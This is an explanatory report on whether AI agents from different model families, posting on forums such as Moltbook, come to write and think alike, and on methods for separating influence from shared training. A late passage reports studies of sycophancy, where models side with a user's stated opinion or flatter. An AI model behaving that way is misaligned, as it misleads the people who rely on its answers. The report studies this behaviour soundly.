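# Do AI agents of different model families come to talk and think alike in shared forums?

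## What is a mixed agent forum, and what would convergence in it mean?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it read files, fetch web pages and post messages without a person typing each request. A mixed agent forum is a shared online space where agents running on models from several developers read and answer each other's posts. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude may reply to one running on OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini or Alibaba's Qwen. The agents often write about consciousness, rights for machines, and humans. If this contact changes what they write, models from rival developers could lose the differences their training gave them and end up with the same phrases and opinions.

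### Moltbook

The best-known forum of this kind is Moltbook, which the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in late January 2026, according to DW's *Moltbook explained* (2026). It works like the discussion site Reddit. An agent writes a post in a topical sub-forum, or submolt. Other agents comment on the post, reply to each other's comments, and vote the post up or down, which gives it a score that the feed can use to rank it. The site's rules let humans read but not post. Li, Ma and colleagues sorted the titles of early posts by topic in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) and found that agent identity and consciousness were a main theme from the first days. Meta bought the site in March, according to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) by Wilson, Dang and colleagues.

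*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) gives the fullest count of activity on Moltbook. It covers 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments that 184,909 agents wrote in 33,324 submolts between 27 January and 6 October 2026. The number of agents active in a week peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell by more than a factor of ten. By October, the forum still gained roughly 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments each day, but only a few tens of new active agents.

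Moltbook also has fewer independent participants than its account numbers imply. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces a screenshot of the homepage showing more than 2.8 million agents. When the count was 1.5 million, the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 people behind those accounts, an average of 88 agents each. If one owner's 88 agents were nearly identical, their similarity could easily be mistaken for a trend across the forum. Activity was also concentrated. Spam bots had flooded fewer than 1% of posts, but De Marzo and colleagues estimated that those posts held about half of all the comments in their dataset. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most active 1% of agents produced 76% of all posts and comments in the first 23 days. People can also get in by posing as agents, as Huamani (2026) noted in *Moltbook,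 the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*.

### One agent's turn

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent going on its owner's computer. The owner chooses the model and installs a Moltbook "skill", a package of plain-text instructions of the sort that the software developer Simon Willison described when the site was new. From then on the agent visits the forum by itself. A visit goes roughly like this:

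1. A timer wakes the agent. The skill sets the interval at 30 minutes in the version that *Form Without Function* (2026) describes; Dube and colleagues give a range from 30 minutes to four hours.
2. OpenClaw assembles the prompt, the text that the model receives. Into it go several files from the owner's machine, which OpenClaw's documentation lists. SOUL.md is the persona file, where the operator describes the agent's character, and MEMORY.md holds long-term notes. The model does not choose to open SOUL.md, according to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*: the text is already in front of it.
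3. The agent downloads Moltbook's current instructions for visitors, then the feed. Wilson and colleagues, who ran thirteen agents on the site for a week, had each one check for replies to its own posts, fetch the 25 newest posts and pick three of interest.
4. The model writes its comments, votes, follows other agents and, if the material prompts it to, composes a post.
5. Moltbook withholds the new text until the agent has solved a scrambled arithmetic problem, within five minutes. Then the text goes up, and other agents can fetch it.
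6. The agent updates its memory. In the protocol of Wilson and colleagues, this step required it to save only the time of the visit.

Text from other model families enters an agent's prompt mainly at the third step, through the feed and replies. Dube and colleagues counted about 25,300 tokens (word pieces) of fixed material in one representative agent's prompt before any post was added, including about 8,000 for tool descriptions and 3,430 for configuration files. A 200-token post made up less than 0.8% of the total. They infer that persona and instructions largely shape what agents write. This is plausible, but a post's share of tokens is a poor measure of its influence, because the reply has to be about the post, however short it is.

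Whether those words outlast the visit depends on the set-up. In the architecture that Dube and colleagues examined, text from the feed disappears after the turn unless the agent writes it to a file. Wilson and colleagues' agents kept one running session across visits, up to 200,000 tokens for some models, and the software summarized the older part when the session filled up. A phrase from another agent could therefore stay in view for some time. Phrases can also persist through saved notes. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) explains that an OpenClaw agent starts each session by reading its logs from that day and the day before. The most durable route is the persona file. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes agents that can edit their own SOUL.md, and a phrase added there appears in every later prompt. Wilson and colleagues didn't let their agents edit this file, to prevent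 such drift. None of these routes changes the model. Anything an agent "learns" on Moltbook is text in its files and session, which an owner can delete.

### Family, vocabulary and stance

A model family is the line of models that one developer makes. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet belong to one family, and GPT 5.4 belongs to another. An agent's family is hard to observe on Moltbook. An agent may run on more than one model, and its configuration files are stored on its owner's machine and can't be read from the site, as *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out. To learn which family wrote a post, researchers must run the agents themselves or find indirect signs.

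Wilson and colleagues did run their own. Five of their agents had the same default persona file and the same routine but different models, and they wrote differently on the same live forum:

| Model behind the agent | Words per post or comment | Question marks per 100 sentences | Phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 216 | 2.1 | 16.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 191 | 1.6 | 20.2 |
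| GPT 5.4 | 96 | 0.0 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 144 | 2.6 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92 | 7.8 | 10.8 |

The two Claude models resemble each other in length and in their readiness to object, as expected if family matters. But the table covers only one agent per model for one week, so we can't tell from it how much two agents on the same model would have differed. Also, only the Gemini agent's wake-up instruction mentioned its persona file. Persona is a serious alternative explanation to family. When Wilson and colleagues kept the model fixed at Gemini and changed only SOUL.md, the average length ranged from 9 to 261 words, far more than it varied between models.

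Vocabulary is the set of words and phrases that a text uses. Stance is the position it takes on a claim: it affirms the claim, denies it or leaves it open. The two can come apart completely. Take these invented sentences about machine consciousness:

- "When my context window closes, a stream of experience ends."
- "When my context window closes, no stream of experience ends, because there never was one."

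They share almost all their vocabulary, and they take opposite stances. Now the reverse:

- "Some machines have feelings."
- "Subjective experience already occurs in silicon."

The two texts share no words, yet both express the view that machines can be conscious. A text can also leave the question open. Dube and colleagues quote a Moltbook agent that asked whether it really found something fascinating or merely produced the matching words, and concluded, "I genuinely can't tell".

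Counting shared words is easy, but it misses paraphrase. Many researchers therefore use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. Dube and colleagues used a small model that turns each text into 384 numbers, and so did Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*. The usual measure of closeness between two such lists, *u* and *v*, is their cosine similarity:

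cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and is near 0 when the texts are largely unrelated. Embeddings capture subject matter well but stance much less reliably. The two sentences about the context window would probably score as very similar, because they discuss the same thing in nearly the same words. High similarity between two families' posts is therefore weak evidence that the families agree.

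### Four things that "convergence" can mean

The narrowest kind of convergence is imitation within one thread. For example, a Claude agent might reply to a GPT agent's post that keeps using the word "substrate" and start using the word too. This is called accommodation, a shift towards the wording or style of the text one is answering. It only requires the post to be in the agent's prompt, and it may disappear the next time the agent runs, with no lasting change to the agent, its model family or the forum.

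An agent has lastingly adopted a word such as "substrate" when it keeps using it in new threads after the post where it first saw the word has left the prompt. This can happen without any imitation in the original thread, for example, if the agent reads the post, does not reply, and saves a note. It can also happen without any change on a larger scale, since one agent's new habit among 185,000 does not move its family's average, and another agent may drop the word the same week.

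The whole forum can also become more uniform, with posts growing more alike whoever writes them, or the gap between families can shrink, with the typical Claude agent and the typical GPT agent coming to differ less. An invented example shows how these two changes differ, though they sound alike. Suppose the forum has two Claude agents and two GPT agents, and we count how many of each agent's last hundred posts contain "substrate".

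| | Claude agents | GPT agents | Gap between family averages | Variance across the forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10, 50 | 50, 90 | 40 | 800 |
| More uniform, same gap | 30, 30 | 70, 70 | 40 | 400 |
| No gap, less uniform | 10, 90 | 10, 90 | 0 | 1,600 |

The variance of the whole forum is the variance within families plus the variance between their averages. In the middle row, agents within each family no longer differ, so the forum is more uniform even though the family averages are as far apart as before. In the bottom row, the family averages are equal, but the forum has split into agents that use the word often and agents that rarely use it.

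Either outcome can occur without any agent adopting anything from another. Agents with unusual habits may leave, or owners may move their agents to another model. A developer may also release a new version that happens to write more like a competitor's model. On a forum whose weekly population has fallen by more than 90%, a change in who is posting could explain almost any trend in the totals.

A stable average can also mislead. Li and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each day's posts to find the forum's daily centre, and separately measured the average similarity between pairs of posts. The centre soon barely changed from day to day, but the similarity between individual posts stayed low. Someone who looked only at the centre might conclude that agents on Moltbook had come to talk alike. Li and colleagues also distinguish similarity across the forum from adaptation by individual agents,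 and they count a change in behaviour as "AI socialization" only if sustained interaction caused it. They did not compare model families.

In this report, convergence means that contact between model families reduces the differences between them. Families can converge in vocabulary, stance or both. For example, two families could adopt each other's common terms and still disagree about whether machines feel anything.

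The clause about cause matters because families can resemble each other for three reasons. They may share a prior, meaning they were alike before any contact, because developers train their models on overlapping text with similar methods. They may write under common circumstances. Every agent that follows the Moltbook skill downloads the same instructions from the same server, including the advice to "be the friend who shows up", and many start from the same default persona file, which opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Or there may be influence, where reading one agent's text changes what another writes. All three could contribute to a single reply. Suppose a Gemini agent describes the end of its session as a small death, in reply to a Claude agent's post that used the same phrase. The Gemini agent may have taken the phrase from the post, but both models were also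 trained on a great deal of human writing about mortality, and both agents' persona files may contain the reminder that they wake up fresh each session.

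## How can influence between families be told apart from what they already share?

Models from different developers give similar answers to the same question before any of them has read another's text. On a forum, this similarity is easy to mistake for an effect of contact, so any claim of convergence requires first measuring how similar the models were beforehand.

### How alike the families are without contact

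The best-known measurement is by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They picked 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as requests for a motto or a product description, and sampled 50 answers to each from every model. They ran more than 70 models and report 25 in detail. No model saw another's answers. The average embedding similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, from a Chinese and an American developer, reached 0.81. Both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a line of iPhone cases.

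These similarity scores need a suitable baseline. Answers to two unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two texts on the same subject and in the same language will score much higher, whoever writes them. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a stricter comparison, drawn from the answers in *Artificial Hivemind*. It pairs answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was still 0.70 when a language model sorted the ideas and 0.72 when a clustering algorithm did. The least similar pairs of models in *Artificial Hivemind* scored about the same, at 0.71. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. But the original study's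 percentage used in that comparison is for repeated answers from a single model, so the difference could be smaller for answers from different models.

Models may also resemble each other because they all resemble people. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models by what each compared time to, and 90% compared it to a river. That could be a failing the models share, or it could reflect a metaphor people have used since Heraclitus. Neither study has human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but suspected that language models had written most of what their crowd workers submitted.

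Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, used a better source, a set of 390 prompts in 13 languages for which volunteers had already written about three answers each. They gave the same prompts to 23 open-weight models (which anyone can download) from five families.

| Where the two answers to a prompt come from | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model, sampled twice | 0.857 |
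| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

All ten pairings of families scored above the human level, with the lowest at 0.717. Basque was the only language in which people were more alike than models. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, and the checks for length covered only repeated answers from one model, so length could account for some of the difference between models and people. The sample also leaves out Claude, GPT and Gemini, the families that matter most on a forum like Moltbook.

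The table gives a rough idea of how much contact could increase similarity between models. Two answers from different models are 0.107 less similar than two answers from the same model, so even if contact erased every difference between models, similarity would rise by only about that much. Any convergence on a forum would be small compared with the similarity that already exists.

The pattern holds on other tasks. When models retold proverbs for *Same Lesson, Different Story* (2026), similarity between families ranged from 0.78 to 0.88. Microsoft's Phi and Alibaba's Qwen were the most similar pair, slightly more alike than two sets of answers from Meta's LLaMA (0.87), one prompted in a single language and the other across languages. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites experiments by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to standard creativity tests resembled each other more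 than people's did, even after the researchers controlled for the structure of the answers.

Nobody has settled why model families are already similar. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* points to similar architectures, the common pretraining task of predicting the next token, and overlapping methods of fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues add shared data pipelines and contamination from synthetic data, which is text that models wrote. Synthetic data makes existing similarity harder to separate from influence, because a developer who trains on a rival's output lets one family shape another. But this influence comes from months of training, not from an agent reading a forum thread, and it appears in a new model version.

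### What else looks like influence

Suppose the distance between the average Claude post and the average GPT post on a forum falls from 0.40 to 0.30 over three months. (The figures here and in the later worked examples are invented.) Contact between the families could explain the fall, but so could several other things.

Some shared influences act on all agents at once. When Meta bought Moltbook in March, agents of every family had the same event to write about, and their vocabulary could have overlapped more that week even if none had read another's posts. An edit to Moltbook's shared instructions would have the same effect. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) uses the term environmental confounding for cases where people with a tie also share surroundings that can change them both.

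Others concern who is writing. People write some posts themselves, and one owner may give the same persona file to agents on two different models, whose posts would then resemble each other because of the owner. Communities can also look alike because they share authors. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) compared lists of each community's 200 most distinctive words and found an overlap of 0.340 between communities on Moltbook and 0.221 on Reddit, which looks like homogenization. Repeating the analysis with only the agents that post in a single community showed that most of the effect came from agents that wrote in several communities and took their habits with them.

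The models in a family can also change. Suppose a new GPT version happens to write more like Claude, at a distance of 0.20 instead of 0.40. If half of the GPT agents move to it, the family's average distance falls to 0.30, even though no agent has learned anything from another. Developers sometimes change a model without changing its name, so even an agent's owner may not notice. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), which studied how submolts on Moltbook grow apart, guarded against such updates by subtracting each week's platform-wide average embedding from every post. This is a sensible check on drift that affects all submolts, but it can't help with families, because subtracting the same quantity from both families leaves the distance between their averages unchanged.

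Wrong family labels do their own damage. If a share *e* of the posts labelled Claude really come from GPT agents, and the same share of the posts labelled GPT come from Claude agents, the distance between the labelled averages is:

measured distance = (1 − 2*e*) × true distance

If the true distance between two families stays at 0.40 while the labeling error rate rises from zero to 12.5%, the measured distance falls to 0.30. Labels that researchers infer from writing style can also hide real change, because the classifier might label a Claude agent that has adopted GPT's style as GPT.

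The remaining alternative is the hardest to remove, because it comes from the agents' own choice of what to read.

### Why records of who answered whom are not enough

An agent whose persona file makes it dwell on memory will pick threads about memory, and its posts will resemble the others there whether or not those posts influenced it. Social scientists call the tendency to associate with similar people homophily, and the spread of a behaviour from one person to another contagion.

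Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, use the example of two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Ian might jump because Joey's example inspired him. Or they might have become friends through a love of roller-coasters, which comes from a taste for thrills that also leads them both to jump. Or they might both jump because the bridge is collapsing. Stopping Joey would make Ian less likely to jump in the first case, but would make no difference to Ian in the other two.

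Their proof that observation can't separate these cases in general uses very little. Translated to a forum, each agent has hidden traits, such as its persona file, its saved notes and its exact model. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The hidden traits of agent *j* shape what *j* wrote yesterday.
2. The traits of *i* and *j* together affect whether *i* reads *j*.
3. Among pairs in which *i* does read *j*, yesterday's text from *j* therefore carries information about the traits of *i*.
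4. The traits of *i* shape what *i* writes today.

Yesterday's text from agent *j* can predict today's text from agent *i* even if *i* would have written the same thing without reading it. Controlling for *i*'s earlier posts or for public traits does not fix this. Researchers would need to observe every trait that affects both what an agent reads and what it writes. They can't do that on Moltbook because persona files and notes are private.

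It is hard to tell from an agent's first post in a community whether the agent already resembled that community or was influenced by it. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* examined 21,849 cases of an agent's first post in a submolt. On average, the post had a similarity of 0.47 to the centre of the chosen submolt, against 0.34 to the centre of a random other one. The researchers conclude that agents join communities that already suit them. That is plausible, but an OpenClaw agent normally downloads the feed before it writes, so its first post may match the submolt because the agent has just read other posts there, which would be influence. The agents' public profiles explained only 5.6% of the variation in the match, which fits either explanation.

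Some researchers try to separate influence from existing similarity statistically. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) estimates how far agents' gendered style of writing moved towards that of the agents they followed. One of its two estimates uses an instrumental variable, which is something that changes what the followed agents write and can affect the follower only through that text. Influence was close to zero at first, then modest but positive between weeks 33 and 48, so a study of only the first few months would have missed it. The instrumental-variable estimate is valid only if the instrument has no other way of affecting the follower, which data alone can't confirm.

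Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, described a further obstacle, the reflection problem, which arises when researchers ask whether a group's average behaviour influences its members. The average is made up of the members' behaviour, so the two move together even if the group has no influence. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compares this to watching a person and their mirror image. An observer who knew nothing about optics could not work out which one causes the other to move, however long they watched.

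A little algebra makes the problem exact. The version here simplifies the linear model in the working paper, Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*. Let *y* be how often an agent uses some word, *z* how often it would use the word if nobody influenced it, *m* the forum's average, and *β* the strength of the forum's influence:

*y* = *βm* + *z*

Averaging over all agents gives *m* = *βm* + *z̄*, where *z̄* is the average of *z*, and therefore:

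*m* = *z̄* / (1 − *β*)

Suppose agents on a forum use "substrate" in 30 of every 100 posts. They might do so without any influence on each other. Or *β* might be 0.5, in which case they would use the word in only 15 of every 100 posts on their own, and mutual influence doubles the rate. Because the average is 30 in both cases, we can't tell which is true by collecting more posts from the same forum.

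Manski also proves that researchers can't infer from behaviour which group each individual responds to unless they already know it. In a forum, an agent's group is the set of posts that entered its prompt, and the public record shows which posts it commented on but not which ones it read. Manski names two other sources of evidence, people's own explanations and experiments that assign individuals to groups at random. With language models, researchers have to rely on experiments, because explanations are weak evidence. A model's account of why it chose a word is itself generated text and may not describe what produced the word.

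### Tests, from weaker to stronger

The easiest test is to shuffle partners. Researchers measure how similar each reply is to the post it answers, then reassign the replies at random among posts from the same submolt and day and measure again. The models' general likeness and the topic of the day can't explain any similarity above the shuffled level. But shuffling breaks every link between reply and post at once, so the excess could come from influence, from the agent's choice of post, or simply from the reply being about what it answers. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* shuffled vote scores in a similar way. Posts close to the centre of their submolt earned higher scores, with a regression coefficient of 0.28, compared with an average of 0.0008 after shuffling. The association is clearly not due to chance, but it is still unclear whether conformity earns votes or whether good posts happen to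 be both typical and popular.

A more demanding comparison uses a post that the agent did not read. Shalizi and Thomas describe the logic in connection with work by Elwert and Christakis. The researcher finds a third party who is as similar to the subject as the partner is but can't have influenced the subject. The subject's apparent dependence on this third party shows how much homophily produces by itself, and only the additional dependence on the partner can be influence. On a forum, the third party could be a post from the same day, by the same family and on the same topic as the one the agent answered. Li and colleagues, in their study of socialization, drew at random from the day's posts that the agent had not commented on. A random post controls for the day's news but not for the agent's interests, which tends to make influence look too large. The comparison will understate the effect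 of reading if both posts were in the agent's prompt, which may well happen, since an agent may load 25 posts in a visit and answer only three.

Comparing an agent with its own earlier posts controls for whatever stays constant about it, including its model and persona. Li and colleagues also made this comparison, using 20 posts before a comment and 20 after it. But it doesn't control for anything that changes at about the same time as the comment. For example, an owner may rewrite the persona file, and the agent may then both seek out new threads and write differently. Or an agent may comment on a thread about memory in the middle of a run of its own posts about memory. Its posts are then already similar to the thread before the comment and become less similar when the run ends, which could cancel out a small real effect.

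None of these methods shows what the agents would have written without the other family. To estimate that, researchers need a no-contact baseline, with the same models, persona files and topics but no text from another family. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) gets one from self-play, in which a model talks to a copy of itself. A baseline also avoids the reflection problem. If agents without contact use "substrate" in 15 of 100 posts, and agents on the forum use it in 30 of 100, the algebra above gives a *β* of 0.5.

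The baseline has to match the forum closely, because how similar the models' answers are depends on the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, then asked again with an added line that cast the model as a poet known for startling images. The effective rank of the pooled answers, roughly the number of independent directions in which their embeddings vary, rose from 44 to 120. A persona file is an instruction of the same kind. A baseline built from bare prompts would probably overstate how alike agents with colourful personas are before they interact, so the forum could seem to have driven the families apart. Even a careful baseline misses things found only on the live forum, such as old notes, other tools and owners who intervene.

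Randomised feeds solve most of this problem. When researchers randomly choose whose posts each agent sees, hidden traits no longer affect who reads whom, so the second step of Shalizi and Thomas's argument fails. Researchers should randomise whole forums rather than agents within one forum. Otherwise a phrase can pass from a GPT agent to a Claude agent with a mixed feed, and from there to a Claude agent that was supposed to see only Claude posts. They should also count every agent under the feed it was assigned, including agents that ignored it, because counting only those that replied would let the agents' own choices affect the comparison again.

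A randomised feed can show that the other family's text changed what agents wrote, but not that the agents copied its wording. For example, GPT agents might write more about software, and Claude agents that read their posts might take up the subject but keep their own style. A post might also prompt agents to use a phrase that it doesn't contain but that both models already favoured, such as "small death" for the end of a session.

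Researchers can test for influence by planting an invented word that no model would produce by itself, such as "brindlome" for the time between two of an agent's sessions. They first check that the word is absent from a large sample of each model's ordinary writing. If it appears in none of 10,000 texts, its true rate is very likely below 3 in 10,000. They then give the word to a few Claude agents on randomly chosen forums and count how often GPT agents use it there and elsewhere. If it appears in 2% of GPT posts on the forums where it was planted and in none elsewhere, what the models already share can't be the reason.

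Planted words are the strongest evidence that something passed between families, but they are weak evidence of how much the families' ordinary writing has converged. An odd word may spread, or fail to spread, because it is odd. An agent may also write "brindlome" only to ask what it means, without adopting it. Two families could pick up a dozen invented words from each other and still differ as much as before in length, tone and opinion. Measuring the overall effect still requires randomised feeds and a measure of the distance between families.

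### How much of a fall is due to contact

The forum where the distance between Claude and GPT posts fell from 0.40 to 0.30 could be compared with a second set of forums, assigned at random, where each agent sees only posts from its own family. The distance might fall there too, but only to 0.36.

| Feed | Distance at the start | Distance after three months | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from both families | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
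| Posts from the agent's own family | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

The effect of cross-family contact is the difference between the two falls:

(0.40 − 0.30) − (0.40 − 0.36) = 0.06

Economists call this a difference-in-differences. Of the 0.10 fall in the mixed forums, 0.06 is due to contact between the families, and 0.04 would have happened anyway. Measuring only the mixed forums would have overstated the effect of contact by two thirds.

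Own-family feeds make a better control than empty ones because agents in both groups then read, reply, fill their memory files, follow the same platform instructions and are exposed to the same news and model updates. The 0.04 fall in distance in the own-family group includes the effects of all these shared conditions. Subtracting it from the fall on the mixed forums assumes that, without cross-family contact, the distance there would also have fallen by 0.04. Random assignment justifies this assumption on average, but it would be a guess if owners or agents had chosen the feeds.

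But reading only one's own family is also a kind of exposure, and it might exaggerate that family's habits. Suppose the distance between families grows from 0.40 to 0.46 with own-family feeds and stays at 0.40 with mixed ones. The calculation again gives 0.06, yet the families with mixed feeds are as far apart as when they started. Contact has kept them from moving apart, which is a real effect, but most people wouldn't describe it as "they came to talk alike". Studies should therefore always report both distances next to the result. A third group with no feed would show whether own-family reading pushed the families apart.

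Chance could also produce a difference between forums. Agents on one forum affect each other, so a forum with a thousand agents counts as one observation. Suppose distances vary across identical forums with a standard deviation of 0.03. The difference between one mixed forum and one own-family forum then has a standard deviation of 0.03 × √2, or about 0.042, so a difference of 0.06 could easily be due to chance. With ten forums of each kind, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages drops to about 0.013, and a difference of 0.06 would be hard to attribute to chance.

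### Why direction matters as well as distance

A distance has two ends, and the same fall can come about in very different ways. Put both families on a line, with Claude's starting point at 0 and GPT's at 0.40. With own-family feeds they end at 0.02 and 0.38. All of the other rows below end with a distance of 0.30:

| Effect of contact | Claude ends at | GPT ends at | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
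| None (own-family feeds) | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Only GPT moves | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Only Claude moves | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Both move halfway | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Claude chases GPT | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.30 |

In the second row, Claude's habits are spreading through the forum, and in the third, GPT's are. In the last row, GPT moves away from Claude, but Claude moves toward GPT faster. Ko and Geiping faced the same ambiguity with real models. Conversation brought the endpoints of 17 pairs closer by 23.6% on average, but that average can't be used to tell which model moved. The shifts have to be measured from the own-family endpoints, 0.02 and 0.38, because measuring from the starting points would include drift that happens without contact.

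Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so families can also move in directions that bring them neither closer together nor further apart. If both adopted the same new house style, each would move far from its baseline while the distance between them stayed the same. A study that measured only the distance between families would then report that contact had no effect.

Forum records can show an asymmetry that looks like influence even when there is none. Suppose agent *i* reads *j* but *j* never reads *i*, and the text of *i* tracks that of *j* more closely than the reverse. Christakis and Fowler inferred influence from this kind of asymmetry in friendships among people, but Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network in which nobody influenced anybody and the asymmetry still appeared. It can arise when those whom others follow differ systematically in some hidden trait, and when that trait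 relates to behaviour differently at different levels of the trait. A forum could easily meet the first condition, for example if the agents that attract the most readers run mainly on one family's models.

Invented words planted by researchers are a safer guide to influence, because the researchers know where each word began. They can give one new word to Claude agents and another to GPT agents on the same forum. The Claude agents' word might then appear in 12% of GPT posts, and the GPT agents' word in only 3% of Claude posts. That gap could arise because one word is catchier, so the researchers should swap the two families' words on half of the forums.

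## Do models pick up the wording of the text they reply to?

People who talk to each other tend to come to match each other's accent, pauses, sentence length and grammar, mostly without noticing. *Chameleons in imagined conversations* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee, 2011) describes an experiment by Levelt and Kelter in which callers asked shopkeepers, "At what time does your shop close?" The shopkeepers were more likely to answer "At five o'clock" than "five o'clock".

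The social psychologist Howard Giles built communication accommodation theory on observations of this kind. Speakers may accommodate to win the other person's approval, to be understood, or to keep up a good image of themselves. They can also diverge, and sometimes only one speaker adjusts. In one study, Americans took up their Japanese partners' rate of "uh-huh" and similar sounds, while the Japanese speakers kept to their own. A language model has no obvious need for approval, but researchers can measure whether it accommodates without settling why.

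### The standard measure

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Gamon and Dumais (2011), in *Mark My Words! Linguistic Style Accommodation in Social Media*, devised the usual measure for conversations on Twitter. It takes one person who posts, one who replies, and some feature of wording:

accommodation = P(reply has the feature | post has it) − P(reply has the feature)

Both probabilities cover only this person's replies to this partner. Suppose a GPT agent has replied to a Claude agent 100 times, and 12 of the replies contain "perhaps". The Claude agent used "perhaps" in 20 of its posts, and 6 of the 20 replies to those posts contain it too:

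6/20 − 12/100 = 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18

If the GPT agent used "perhaps" in 12% of its replies whether or not the post contained the word, the score would be zero, even if the Claude agent used it just as often. The score therefore doesn't count habits that the two agents simply have in common. A negative score means that the replying agent uses a word less often when the post contains it.

The measure works badly for topic words. Suppose 20 of the Claude agent's posts mention "memory", 14 of the 20 replies to them do too, and 20 of all 100 replies do. The score is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50, nearly three times the score for "perhaps", yet the GPT agent may only have stayed on the subject. Researchers therefore prefer function words, such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions. *Echoes of power* (2011) uses eight classes of them, chosen because they carry little meaning of their own. A reply on any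 subject needs function words, and its author can usually choose a phrasing with more or fewer of them.

The use of function words can depend partly on topic. For example, a post about what agents cannot do invites replies with "not" in them. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee checked for this by comparing each line of film dialogue with the reply right after it and with the replier's next line, two lines after that. The two replies are usually on the same topic, but the score was always lower for the later one, so topic can't explain all of the echo.

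Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found that people talking on Twitter tended to match each other's use of 13 of 14 classes of style words, all except "you" and related words. *Exploring Linguistic Style Matching in Online Communities* (2023) found that Reddit comments with more function words also received replies with more function words, up to a plateau.

The formula has another weakness, which matters for long posts. If *p* is the share of posts that have the feature, a little algebra turns it into:

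accommodation = (1 − *p*) × [P(reply has it | post has it) − P(reply has it | post lacks it)]

In the "perhaps" example, this is 0.8 × (0.30 − 0.075) = 0.18. When nearly every post has the feature, 1 − *p* is close to zero, and so is the score, however strongly the replying agent reacts. Tweets had at most 140 characters, so many lacked an article. The Claude agents that Wilson and colleagues ran on Moltbook averaged about 200 words, and almost all English text of that length contains an article. On an agent forum, researchers would do better to count function words per hundred words than to record only whether any appear.

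### Why a language model copies

A language model writes one token at a time, computing each token's probability from all the text in its context. Any post in the prompt therefore affects the probability of every word in the reply.

Induction heads are a well-understood mechanism for exact copying. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes an induction head as a circuit that learns to complete repeated sequences. If the context contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, the circuit predicts B. It needs two layers. The first attaches a record of the previous token to each token. The second finds the place where that record matches the current token and copies the token there. For example, suppose a model splits the invented word "brindlome" into "brind" and "lome". If the word is in the context and the reply contains "brind", an induction head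 makes "lome" likely to come next, even though the word never occurred in training. This mechanism doesn't explain why the model would start writing the borrowed word.

Models may pick up the wording of the text they reply to because of how their training text is written. Most documents have a single author and keep to one style, so a model that predicts them well learns to continue in the style it has been given. Human dialogue also contains echoes. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee studied about 220,000 exchanges from film scripts and found that characters echoed each other in all nine classes of function words they tested. Screenwriters don't gain their characters' approval by writing these echoes, so echoing seems to be part of what people think a conversation sounds like. A model could learn it from written dialogue without any social motive.

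Developers then train the model further, on example answers and on judgments of which answers are better (preference training). This can add deference to the other speaker or remove it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage. On questions where the user first states an opinion, the base models sided with the user about 72% of the time. Training on example answers raised this to between 80% and 92%, but it also made all three models less likely to give up a correct answer when the user objected. Preference training, which many researchers blame for flattery, increased it in only four of nine comparisons. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), preference training increases flattery only when agreeable answers are over-represented among the answers that earn high reward.

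These tests measure whether a model agrees with a claim, and a model can agree in its own words. Most also involve a human user. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that, on factual and moral questions, models deferred more to opinions attributed to human experts than to the same opinions attributed to other language models. A habit of deferring to users may therefore carry over only partly to a thread of agents.

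### Models placed in human conversations

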